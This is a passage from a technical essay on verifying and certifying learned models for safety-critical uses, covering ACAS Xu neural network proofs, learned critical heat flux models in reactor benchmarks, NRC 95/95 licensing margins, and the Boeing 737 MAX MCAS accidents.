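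Once a program has fixed each unit as on or off, the network is a set of linear equations, which the simplex method (unrelated to the Simplex architecture) can solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of the combinations. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its weighted sum, then repairs the inconsistency. It considers a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately only after repairing that unit five times. After splitting about 10 per cent of the units this way, it could often work out the state of all the others.

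### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 networks of an early ACAS Xu prototype. The table shows five of them.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder close, directly ahead and approaching: never advise "clear" | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer for 4 |
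| Same situation: "clear" is never the lowest-ranked advice | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: advise "clear" or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |

Reluplex proved the other five properties for every network tested, though one proof took 50 hours for a single network. The last counterexample listed confirmed that a network differed from the original lookup table. Simulations had also found this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

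The first property covers head-on encounters at distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and combined speeds of at least 1,940 feet per second. The two aircraft would meet in less than a second, and in that time the strongest available turn would move an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. Proving the property therefore does not show that the networks avoid head-on collisions, because a network could satisfy it and its aircraft could still collide every time. The property helps rule out gross errors, but the aircraft's safety depends on the advice it received many seconds earlier.

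Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice at a single moment. In slides for *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues report that about 50 safety properties have been verified for ACAS Xu, and list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the remaining difficulties. Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that their program uses rounded arithmetic for speed. They check the size of the rounding errors but cannot guarantee that the errors never produce a false proof.

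### Following the aircraft and the network together

A closed-loop analysis follows the network's advice, the aircraft's response and the network's next advice until the encounter ends. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021) published a set of closed-loop problems for ACAS Xu that the existing tools found hard to analyse. The next year, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the prototype networks would prevent collisions across their whole operating range. Their method works backwards from a collision:

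1. They round the positions, speeds and headings before these reach the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can simply run it on each one it needs.
2. They divide all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups.
3. For each group, they calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They run the network on those situations and keep only the ones in which it would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
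4. They repeat the third step. If no earlier situation remains, the aircraft cannot reach that collision. If they get back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, they have found a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

They then replay each such path without the rounding. If the original network avoids the collision, they round to smaller steps and search again.

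The assumptions favoured the network. The sensors were perfect, both aircraft kept a constant speed, the aircraft receiving advice followed it exactly and at once, and the intruder flew in a straight line. A real system would have to handle much less favourable conditions, so a proof under these assumptions would be a minimum requirement.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred without the rounding. In one case, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network advised a turn that brought it back. This unneeded turn, a failure of commission, caused the collision. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of success, which compares the number of near mid-air collisions with and without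 the system, can look good even if the system causes some that would not otherwise have happened.

The researchers did prove the system safe when the aircraft's own speed was limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. But those speeds, 682 to 818 miles per hour, are faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof also applies only to the network with rounded inputs, so an operator relying on it would have to keep the rounding in flight. Without the rounding, the researchers found a collision at 964 feet per second, just below the proven range.

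Random simulation under the same assumptions would have missed many of these faults. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found about one collision in every 88,000 encounters. When the altitude difference was changing, they found only about seven in 150 million. None of those involved an own speed above 343 feet per second, so the simulations gave no indication of the collision at 964 feet per second.

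### Why close agreement with the table was not enough

A network that agrees with a table 98 per cent of the time can still be unsafe. It differs from the table on about 2.4 million of the 120 million entries, and a closed-loop search has to find only one bad path through those to show that the network is unsafe. Errors also accumulate during an encounter. If the system gives advice 60 times, and each piece has an independent 2 per cent chance of differing from the table's, the chance of at least one difference is 70 per cent. Errors actually cluster, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

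One difference can also lead to others, because it moves the aircraft into a situation it would not have reached by following the table. The previous advice determines which of the 45 networks runs next, so the system may switch to a different network. The network's own advice causes this distribution shift, and comparing table entries separately cannot measure it.

The way engineers represent the inputs can add to the problem. In one 159-second encounter, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the measured direction of the intruder had jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

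However, they did not analyse the table in the same way, so their results do not show that compression caused the collisions. A slow aircraft might fail to escape a fast one whichever system advised it. Aircraft following the table's advice also had near mid-air collisions in the simulations by Julian and colleagues, although sensor errors and manoeuvring intruders may explain some of them. According to Katz and colleagues, Jeannin and colleagues (2015) analysed an ACAS X controller in table form to look for regions where no collision could occur. Such analysis is necessary even if a network copies its table perfectly, because the copy would include any faults in the table.

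### Keeping the table where the network disagrees

Because the network is meant to copy a complete table, engineers can check its advice against that table. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, by Damour and colleagues, proposes a system that combines the two. They divide the network's inputs into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. For each box, verification programs try to prove that the network gives only advice that the table gives for at least one corner. If they succeed, the network handles that box in flight. For every other box, the aircraft stores the relevant part of the table and uses that instead.

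The switch between them resembles the one in Simplex, but engineers decide before the flight where it will operate. They also deliberately overfit the networks to the table. Overfitting is usually a fault because a model must handle new cases, but here the aim is to match a known table as closely as possible.

Damour and colleagues tried this with both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which gave 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate checker took about 15 minutes, and slower exact programs, including Reluplex, then took 48 to 63 hours to check the boxes it could not settle. Roughly 40,000 boxes failed for networks of the kind that Katz and colleagues had verified, compared with about 170 for networks that Damour and colleagues trained themselves. These counts are estimated from the storage the failed boxes took up, 974 kilobytes and about 4 kilobytes,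 at 24 bytes a box.

The hybrid uses the network only where engineers have proved that it agrees with the table, which directly addresses the problem of replacing a trusted system with a more convenient one. It seems the strongest of these designs, but the demonstration was narrow. Damour and colleagues chose the two speeds because they considered them the worst case most of the time. In Bak and Tran's simulations at equal altitude, the collisions happened at very different speeds, averaging 133 feet per second for the aircraft and 998 for the intruder.

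Covering the full range of speeds would require about 37 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the exact programs would need eight to ten months, or less on several machines. That much computing is realistic for a system that might fly for decades. Pagetti (2023), in *ANITI DAYS 2023*, presents the same hybrid as ongoing work and reports that the networks reduce memory use from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes.

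### Maximum deviation from a trusted model

The hybrid asks whether the network's advice ever departs from the table's. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn the same idea into a general measure for any model f and trusted reference f₀:

maximum deviation = max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

D measures how far apart the two outputs are. C is the certification set, which contains every input the model might receive, however unlikely. For a medical model, it might include a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The maximum deviation gives such a patient the same weight as any other, while an average error gives her little. The reference could be an established medical score, a readable model that experts have checked, or an earlier version with a long record of use.

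This measure is much easier to calculate for simple models. A decision tree divides its inputs into regions, or leaves, and gives the same output throughout each one. If the model has 100 leaves and the reference has 50, a program can find the largest difference between their outputs over all inputs with at most 5,000 comparisons.

An additive model, such as the pneumonia model without its pairwise terms, is also easy to check. Suppose it has ten inputs with 100 possible values each, and the reference is a constant. The inputs have 10²⁰ possible combinations, but each input contributes to the score separately, so a program can find the highest and lowest points of every curve with 1,000 evaluations in total. For ensembles of many trees, Wei and colleagues calculate limits on the deviation from the reference that tighten as the program runs longer.

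In a neural network, the effect of one input usually depends on the others, so a program cannot treat them separately. Wei and colleagues leave methods for neural networks to future work. Their result shows that a computer can find a simple model's worst behaviour exactly, which is a more precise reason to prefer simple models than the claim that people can understand them. In the ACAS Xu case, a decision tree would have disagreed with the table more often than the network did, but engineers could have listed every disagreement.

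A large deviation from the table is not always a fault. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table would have and avoided a near mid-air collision. Wei and colleagues therefore treat the largest deviations as cases for experts to investigate, and warn against choosing a model simply because its largest deviation is the smallest.

### Larger networks

Katz and colleagues verified 300-unit networks, which were ten times larger than earlier methods could handle but are tiny by current standards. *Reluplex* covers only networks built from ReLU units. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, but still cites the nine-year-old ACAS Xu proofs as evidence that the technique could work on real networks.

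Rounding the inputs avoids the limit on network size, because the computer runs the network without analysing its units. Bak and Tran note that their method works with any size or type of network, and might work with other kinds of learned model. However, it is only practical when there are few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five, while an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. Even if each pixel can only be black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. A surrogate with a few measured inputs is therefore a much better candidate for this kind of proof than a camera system.

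### Specifications, sensors and the behaviour of other aircraft

A proof can only establish the property that someone wrote down. Reluplex found that 35 networks sometimes ranked "clear" last for a distant, slow intruder, but the researchers judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the property had not allowed for that, so the fault was in the specification. Finding that fault was useful, but a successful proof could rest on an equally poor specification.

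The rest of the system can also change the advice after the network has produced its scores. ACAS Xu's estimate of its situation is uncertain, so it calculates scores for several possible situations and averages them, weighted by probability. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the network gives a left turn 10 points, "clear" 8 and a right turn 0. In the second, it gives a right turn 10 points, "clear" 8 and a left turn 0. "Clear" ranks second both times, but it averages 8 points and each turn averages 5, so the system advises "clear". The system can therefore advise "clear" even when a proof correctly shows that the network never ranks it first.

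This is one reason to treat proof as only part of the evidence. The NASA memorandum *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists formal methods alongside evidence about the requirements, the training data, the code that runs on the aircraft and its integration into the larger system. It does not specify how much evidence would be enough for a given level of risk.

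Every closed-loop proof also needs an assumption about the other aircraft. Bak and Tran assumed that it flies straight, although real pilots often do not. They could not have allowed for every possible manoeuvre, because a faster aircraft that is trying to cause a collision can defeat any advice, including advice from a hand-written rule.

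## Learned models against accepted tables and rules: reactor heat-transfer benchmarks

Engineers could check the collision-avoidance networks against a complete table, because a computer had produced every entry. For most physical quantities, including critical heat flux, they have only experimental measurements, which always have some error. Nuclear engineers have measured critical heat flux for decades and have a widely used table for it. Dozens of teams have recently tried to beat that table with learned models.

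Water cools a fuel rod well while it boils in separate bubbles, which carry heat away from the surface. This process breaks down when the heat the rod gives off per unit area reaches a limit called the critical heat flux (CHF). In a pressurised-water reactor, a film of steam then covers the rod, which the overtemperature ΔT trip is meant to prevent. In a boiling-water reactor, the layer of water on the rod dries out. The fuel keeps producing heat in both cases, so the metal around it quickly gets hotter, oxidises faster and may fail.

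Reactor designers therefore keep the actual heat flux below the predicted CHF by a safety factor. In *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Vertical Tubes by Physics-informed Neural Networks*, Ahmed, Gatti and Zio (2025) cite a textbook figure of 1.3 for the smallest ratio of predicted CHF to actual heat flux that the NRC accepts. At 1.3, a predicted CHF of 1,300 kilowatts per square metre allows the rod to give off at most 1,000. Uncertainty about CHF restricts how engineers can design and run a reactor, as Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing in Nuclear Engineering*.

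Engineers also use CHF predictions to choose the constants in the ΔT trip, so a CHF model can affect a protective action without holding a veto. Overpredicting CHF may make the trip come too late, which is a failure of omission, while underpredicting it reduces the plant's power output and may cause needless trips. Most of the error figures below ignore direction, so they combine dangerous overpredictions with underpredictions that are only expensive.

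### The 2006 look-up table

The best-known general model of CHF is the 2006 Groeneveld look-up table. It has three inputs: the pressure, the mass flux (the mass of water flowing through each square metre per second) and the quality, which is roughly the fraction of the flow that is steam. A program interpolates between neighbouring entries to get the CHF for a tube 8 mm wide, then adjusts it for the actual diameter D:

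CHF(D) = CHF(8 mm) × (D / 8 mm)^(−0.5)

If the table gives 629 kilowatts per square metre for the 8 mm tube, the formula gives 1,258 for a 2 mm tube and 445 for a 16 mm tube.

The NRC has published most of the data behind the table. Experimenters collected these 24,579 measurements over 60 years, using water in vertical, evenly heated tubes 2 to 16 mm wide. The data come from 59 sources, one of which supplied 5,252 points and another only one. Experimenters detected CHF in different ways, such as watching the flow, measuring temperature or waiting for the tube to burn out.

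On these data, the table has a mean absolute error of 19.8 per cent and a root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, of 36.3 per cent. (Le Corre and colleagues print the two labels the wrong way round; a root-mean-square error can never be smaller than the mean absolute error.) The table's compilers used nearly all of these measurements to build it, so its error on new data could be higher.

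A learned model that beats the table may still be less accurate than the models used to protect real reactors. According to Le Corre and colleagues, the table is not accurate enough for many applications. Designers still rely on formulas, each fitted to measurements on a particular fuel design over a limited range of conditions.

### The OECD benchmark

Many early studies of learned CHF models were separate demonstrations on limited or proprietary data, as *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power for Phase II of the OECD/NEA AI/ML Critical Heat Flux Benchmark* (2025) notes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency organised a benchmark so that teams could compare models on the same data. In the first phase, teams could train on all 24,579 public measurements. They then predicted the CHF in 560 other experiments whose results only the organisers had.

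Most teams used five inputs: tube diameter, heated length, pressure, mass flux and outlet quality. The organisers withheld the inlet temperature from the blind test because a model could have used it with the outlet quality to calculate the heat added to the water, and so scored perfectly without learning anything about boiling.

*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. Most were neural networks, and most of the others were based on decision trees.

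| Test data | Errors of the best learned models |
|---|---|
| Public measurements | 3 to 5 times lower than the table's |
| Blind points inside the training range | 2 to 3 times lower |
| Blind points for tubes wider than 16 mm | 2 times lower |
| Blind points with mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²s | No comparison possible with the table |

The first row overstates the learned models' advantage, because they had trained on much of that data. The second row is the best evidence that they outperform the table in tubes. The organisers do not say whether the blind points were among the proprietary data used to build the table. If they were, the test favoured the table and understated the learned models' advantage.

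Errors rose significantly on blind points outside the training range, which included 219 for wide tubes and 34 for high flow. Networks did particularly badly on wide tubes. Tree-based models seemed to do better, possibly because a tree's prediction usually stays constant beyond its last data point, while a network's can keep rising or falling.

The organisers also asked teams to vary one input while holding the others constant. Most models showed no obvious overfitting, but they disagreed widely where there were no measurements, even inside the overall training range. The 2024 specification gives predictions from the table and an example network for a 6-metre tube at high pressure. As the diameter grows from 2 to 16 mm, the table's prediction falls smoothly from 1,258 to 445 kilowatts per square metre. The network's prediction falls from 658 to 305 at 5 mm, then climbs unevenly to 484 at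 15 mm. At 5 mm, the table's prediction of 796 is 2.6 times the network's.

The network's curve looks less plausible, but the table's curve is smooth only because a formula adjusts it for diameter. If the network is right at 5 mm, the table is dangerously optimistic there.

Nearly every team used heated length as an input, which is also a concern. Including it improves predictions on the public data, but Le Corre and colleagues see no reasonable physical explanation for heated length having an effect in long tubes. Like asthma in the pneumonia records, it may be a proxy, here for a feature of the experiments that would differ in a reactor.

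The benchmark's second phase is meant to address several of these gaps. Teams will estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, try to explain their models and apply them to new geometries. The schedule in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing in Nuclear Engineering* begins with a meeting in May 2026. The first part of the phase covers unevenly heated tubes and ring-shaped channels, with submissions due in September 2027. Rod bundles, the geometry of real fuel, come after that.

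### Average and worst errors in tubes

Ahmed and colleagues trained their models on 80 per cent of the public measurements and tested them on the rest. An ordinary network had a mean absolute error of 10.1 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for the table, even though the table's compilers had used nearly all the test points and the network had not been trained on any of them. About 12 per cent of the network's predictions were still wrong by more than 20 per cent.

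Two other networks were "physics-informed", meaning that training penalised them for departing from W-3, a critical heat flux formula from Westinghouse. The paper concludes that the added physics improved accuracy, but the mean errors of these networks were 10.09 and 10.29 per cent, compared with 10.13 per cent without it. Differences this small could easily come from chance in training.

A hybrid model uses a known formula more directly. The formula makes a first estimate, and a network adds a correction that it has learned from the formula's past errors:

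prediction = formula's estimate + learned correction

In *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built hybrid models on two older formulas, Biasi and Bowring. They ran the models inside CTF, a program that simulates coolant flow through a reactor core, and tested them on 2,458 public measurements kept out of training.

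| Model | Mean error | Largest error | Errors above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biasi formula | 20.6% | 4,630% | 34.2% |
| Bowring formula | 9.0% | 109% | 31.1% |
| Pure network | 3.3% | 68% | 4.3% |
| Biasi hybrid | 5.5% | 4,446% | 10.5% |
| Bowring hybrid | 2.9% | 607% | 3.2% |

The Bowring hybrid had the lowest mean error, but its largest error, 607 per cent, was more than five times that of the formula it was correcting. This must have been a dangerous overprediction, about seven times the true CHF, because even a prediction of zero would be wrong by only 100 per cent. The pure network was slightly less accurate on average but had by far the smallest maximum error.

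The means in the table also leave out each model's 12 largest errors. Furlong and colleagues removed them because a few extreme values, mainly from the Biasi models, distorted the averages. Excluding them is reasonable for describing typical performance, but they are the cases that matter most for a safety veto. The hybrid's worst error alone would add about a quarter of a percentage point to its mean, which is more than half of its lead over the pure network.

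The ranking changed on a second set of tube data, the 224 Bennett dryout experiments. The Biasi hybrid was the best model, with a mean error of 3.6 per cent and a largest error of 18 per cent, compared with 7.8 and 32 per cent for the pure network. The two formulas had mean errors of about 9.5 per cent, excluding 18 experiments for which they predicted a CHF of zero. A prediction of zero is badly wrong, but it would trigger a needless shutdown rather than prevent a necessary one.

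All the Bennett experiments lay inside the range of the training data. The public database does not contain them, but it includes 198 measurements from an earlier Bennett report, some at similar pressures and in tubes of about the same width. The Bennett results are therefore evidence about new experiments under familiar conditions.

### From tubes to rod bundles

Reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods, and water flows through the gaps between them. The water can mix between neighbouring channels, and the grids that hold the rods in place disturb its flow. A model trained only on data from isolated tubes has had no examples of these conditions.

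Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, tested such models on eight experiments with a 25-rod bundle. A hybrid based on the look-up table did best, with a reported mean error of 1.30 per cent, but overpredictions and underpredictions cancel in that figure. Individual errors ranged from −14.8 to +13.5 per cent. Their average size was 6.4 per cent, still much lower than for the table alone (21.3 per cent) or the pure network (14.8 per cent).

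The hybrid overpredicted critical heat flux in six of the eight experiments. The other five models, including the three older ones, underpredicted it in all eight. The hybrid was the most accurate model, but also the only one that made errors in the dangerous direction. A safety factor of 1.3 would have covered its largest overprediction but used up nearly half of the margin.

Eight experiments are too few to establish a general bias. Later in 2026, *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on 4,863 experiments with square bundles. The "local" models use only conditions at the point of interest, while the others also use heated length. All six learned models were trained only on tubes.

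| Model | Median error, tubes | Median error, bundles | Bundle errors above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 45.7% |
| W-3 formula | not tested | 24.5% | 49.0% |
| Bowring formula | 32.5% | 36.9% | 64.6% |
| Pure network, local | 7.6% | 20.2% | 38.7% |
| Table hybrid, local | 6.9% | 15.5% | 29.1% |
| Bowring hybrid, local | 7.7% | 28.7% | 56.7% |
| Pure network with length | 5.4% | 18.3% | 32.0% |
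| Table hybrid with length | 5.1% | 21.8% | 43.2% |
| Bowring hybrid with length | 5.5% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Five of the six learned models had lower median errors than all three older methods, so some of what they learned from tubes carried over to bundles. But the best model on tubes, the table hybrid with heated length, came fifth of the six on bundles and was only slightly better than the table itself. A team that chose its model from the tube results would have missed most of the possible benefit. Even the best model on bundles was wrong by more than 25 per cent in 29 per cent of cases.

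The models did worse partly because the bundle conditions differed from the tube data used for training. In 67 per cent of bundle cases, every input was within the range of the tube data when checked separately. But only 49 per cent of cases were inside the region the tube data covered when the inputs were considered together, or 36 per cent with heated length included. The typical bundle case was also about 29 times as far from the nearest training point as the training points were from one another (0.692 compared with 0.024, on a standardised scale). A random test on held-out tube data is therefore much easier, because nearly every test point has a close neighbour in the training set.

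The diameter input means different things for tubes and rod bundles. In the tube data it is the width of the tube, while for a bundle engineers calculate an equivalent diameter from the shape of the gap between rods. In a third of the bundle cases, this equivalent diameter was larger than any tube diameter in the training data. Checking that the value is in range would not detect the difference in meaning.

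Other results were more favourable to the learned models. The table's median error rose from 21.4 per cent with even heating along the rods to 25.0 per cent with uneven heating, which is closer to real fuel. The local table hybrid's median error barely changed, from 14.6 to 14.9 per cent, although it had trained only on evenly heated tubes. All nine methods tended to underpredict CHF, so the dangerous overprediction in the eight earlier experiments was not a general pattern.

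Some of the error may come from the simulation rather than the CHF models. CTF estimates the conditions in each channel, and in one example the choice of a single coefficient for mixing between channels changed the ratio of critical to actual heat flux by more than 45 per cent. The results also omit 72 experiments because the simulation did not converge. Most of these were at low flow, a condition a reactor would face if its coolant pumps stopped, and about a quarter of the low-flow simulations failed.

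These studies do not support a general preference for either hybrids or pure networks. Hybrids have a clear advantage when data are scarce. In an earlier study that Furlong, Zhao and colleagues describe, a pure network with only nine training points had an error of 48 per cent, while two hybrids stayed below 6.4 per cent. With thousands of points, which approach does better depends on the formula, the inputs and the test. The local Bowring hybrid retained much of its formula's error in bundles, and the hybrid with the best average in tubes had a much larger maximum error than the pure network.

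The 2.9 per cent error from 2025 should not be compared with the bundle results, because that hybrid used conditions at the tube's inlet. These determine the conditions at the outlet only if no water enters or leaves on the way. That assumption fails in a bundle, so the later study excluded such models. The hybrid had the lowest error in these studies but would be unsuitable for a reactor core.

Engineers could easily add a safeguard to a hybrid by capping the learned correction at, for example, 20 per cent of the accepted formula's estimate. The hybrid's prediction could then never exceed the formula's by more than that, but it would lose accuracy wherever the formula needs a larger correction.

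### How licensing rewards known uncertainty

Nuclear regulators have accepted more accurate models before. In the 1970s, US rules required owners to calculate what would happen if a reactor lost its coolant, using the deliberately pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K to 10 CFR Part 50. For example, the calculation had to start at 102 per cent of licensed power and include 20 per cent more heat from radioactive decay than the draft standard of the time predicted. Once a spot on a fuel rod reached critical heat flux (CHF), the calculation had to assume that normal boiling would not resume there during the first stage of the accident, even if conditions seemed to allow it.

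These assumptions compensated for poor knowledge of the physics. In 1988, after years of experiments, the NRC amended its rules to allow realistic, or "best-estimate", calculations as an alternative. An owner who used them had to quantify the uncertainty and show with high probability that the fuel would stay within its limits, such as a maximum cladding temperature of 2,200°F. Under NRC guidance, 95 per cent is an acceptable probability.

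Analysts commonly show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of possible runs of an accident simulation would stay below the temperature limit, a standard called 95/95. One method is to run the simulation 59 times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain inputs. The chance that all 59 temperatures fall below the level that 95 per cent of possible runs would stay under is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so there is a 95 per cent chance that the highest of them is above that level. The 3/n rule for failure-free tests is based on the same calculation.

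In 2000 the NRC made a smaller change on the same principle, allowing plants to assume less than the extra 2 per cent of power if they could show that their instruments measured power more accurately. Many plants then installed better flow meters and gained permission to raise their output slightly.

The NRC applies the 95/95 standard to CHF as well. Its review plan asks for 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence, that the hottest rod will not reach CHF in normal operation or in foreseeable disturbances. Engineers compare a formula with experiments and calculate the lowest acceptable ratio of predicted CHF to actual heat flux:

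lowest ratio = 1 / (m − k × s)

Here m is the average ratio of measured to predicted CHF, and s is the standard deviation of that ratio. The factor k is larger when there are fewer tests. W-3's limit is 1.3, while WRB-1, a later Westinghouse formula fitted to rod-bundle data, has a limit of 1.17. A more accurate formula can therefore give a plant more operating margin.

A model with a lower average error can also receive less credit. Suppose an accepted formula and a learned model are both right on average (m = 1), and their errors are normally distributed. The learned model has smaller errors, but engineers have only ten tests of it in the relevant kind of bundle.

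| | Accepted formula | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of error | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Standard deviation, s | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Relevant tests | 1,000 | 10 |
| Factor k for 95/95 | 1.73 | 2.91 |
| Lowest acceptable ratio | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Highest heat flux allowed, as a share of predicted CHF | 83% | 80% |

The plant must run at lower power with the more accurate model, because ten tests leave too much doubt about how large its errors can be. If the standard deviation stayed the same, the learned model would need only 18 tests to match the formula's limit, and 1,000 tests would lower its limit to 1.14, which is clearly better than the formula's.

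That seems a small penalty, but it holds only if the errors follow a bell curve. The Bowring hybrid's errors had a standard deviation of about 3 per cent with the largest left out, and a bell curve that narrow would practically never produce an error of 607 per cent. Without assuming a distribution for the errors, engineers need at least 59 relevant tests to make any 95/95 claim, and with exactly 59 the largest overprediction sets the limit.

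Meeting the 95/95 standard would still not make a model fit to hold a veto. A model that overpredicted CHF sevenfold in one case in 1,000 could meet it, because the standard does not restrict how large the worst 5 per cent of errors can be. Regulators can accept this when a model sets an operating limit, since reactors usually run some way below that limit and separate protections remain. A model that could cancel a trip would remove one of those protections.

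### A surrogate for 12,000 flights

An aviation study shows another way to make predictions cautious. Vapour in an airliner's fuel tanks can explode if there is enough oxygen, so some aircraft pump nitrogen-rich air into the tanks. To certify such a system, manufacturers simulate more than 10,000 flights and estimate how much of the time the tanks across a fleet could ignite. In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues at Ghent University and Boeing trained networks to imitate this slow simulation. They used 12,000 simulated flights, a quarter of them for testing.

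The networks predict ten temperatures and nine oxygen levels for every minute of a flight. A separate rule classifies the minute as flammable if at least one temperature is in the dangerous range and at least one oxygen level is above a limit. Engineers can make the result more cautious by widening the temperature range and lowering the oxygen limit. The system then misses fewer flammable minutes but raises more false alarms. This adjustment is easy to inspect because it changes only the rule and requires no retraining. Heidari and colleagues describe it but report no results for it.

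Overall accuracy is not very informative here. The researchers' earlier model was 99.918 per cent accurate but missed 6.3 per cent of the flammable minutes. The best new version, which averages several networks, was 99.973 per cent accurate and missed 1.4 per cent. The published figures imply that only about 0.7 per cent of minutes were flammable, so a model that called every minute safe would have been about 99.3 per cent accurate.

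The earlier model raised almost as many false alarms as it missed flammable minutes, so its total count of flammable minutes was only about 0.3 per cent too low. That may be adequate for estimating a fleet's total exposure, but much less so if the model could switch off the nitrogen supply whenever it classified a tank as safe, because a false alarm on one flight does not protect passengers on another flight where the model misses a flammable tank.

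The networks' uncertainty estimates gave some warning of unusual cases. When the researchers left maintenance flights out of the training data, the separately trained networks disagreed more about those flights than about ordinary ones. But the researchers found this method occasionally overconfident, so agreement between the networks does not prove that a case is familiar. Comparisons with simulated flights also cannot reveal errors in the simulation.

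### From a benchmark score to a veto

Suppose an engineer wants a learned CHF model to cancel ΔT trips that it classifies as unnecessary, and claims that it will make a dangerous mistake on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Even if all 24,579 public measurements were independent tests and the model passed every one, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of dangerous mistakes would be about 1 in 8,200, which is too high to support the claim. Even with a perfect score on the 560 blind points alone, the limit would be about 1 in 190.

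The benchmarks also do not test the conditions in which a model would veto a trip. The public measurements come from steady conditions, whereas a reactor usually trips when its temperature, pressure or flow is changing. A critical heat flux (CHF) model needs the flow and steam quality beside the hottest rod as inputs, and plant instruments generally do not measure these directly. They would have to come from a simulation running alongside the reactor, and errors in that simulation could make the model cancel a necessary trip. The most useful test would use cases in which the rule required a trip and the model indicated that none was needed, but none of these benchmarks includes any.

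A benchmark can still rule a model out, and a sevenfold overprediction should do so until someone explains it. A benchmark can also support a more limited use, in which engineers could use a learned model to recalculate the constants in the ΔT rule, add a 95/95 margin based on tests in the right kind of bundle, and have the regulator examine the new constants before the plant uses them. The model's accuracy would give the plant fewer needless trips or more power, and the model would have no way to block the rule from shutting the reactor down.

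## What accidents, rescues and user experiments show about automatic overrides

None of the heat-transfer benchmarks includes a case where a model overrules a protection, but aircraft have had automatic overrides for decades. These systems act without the operator's consent, and sometimes against the operator's commands. Investigators have reconstructed some of their failures second by second, and the US Air Force has counted some of their rescues. For each case we can ask what the system could override, what evidence it acted on, what happened, and what people changed afterwards.

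### The Boeing 737 MAX

A wing stalls if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to improve its handling at high angles. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle rose too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The rule was very simple, and the US regulator had certified the aircraft with MCAS.

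MCAS could overrule pilots who pulled back on the control column. Pulling back normally interrupts any electric command that is moving the stabiliser nose-down, but Boeing disabled this cutout while MCAS was operating. Pilots could still move the stabiliser back with their trim switches or disconnect its motor. If they used the trim switches and the measured angle of attack stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they let go.

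The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Jakarta with a left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The sensor had been miscalibrated during a repair, and nobody had noticed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered each push with enough trim to keep control. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died. Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down a 737 MAX in Ethiopia and killed 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Regulators then grounded the fleet.

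Another crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same faulty sensor the night before the crash. They saved the flight by disconnecting the stabiliser motor, but only after about 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations. According to the Indonesian investigation, Boeing had assumed that crews would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds, even though they did not know MCAS existed, and it never tested repeated activations in the simulator (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

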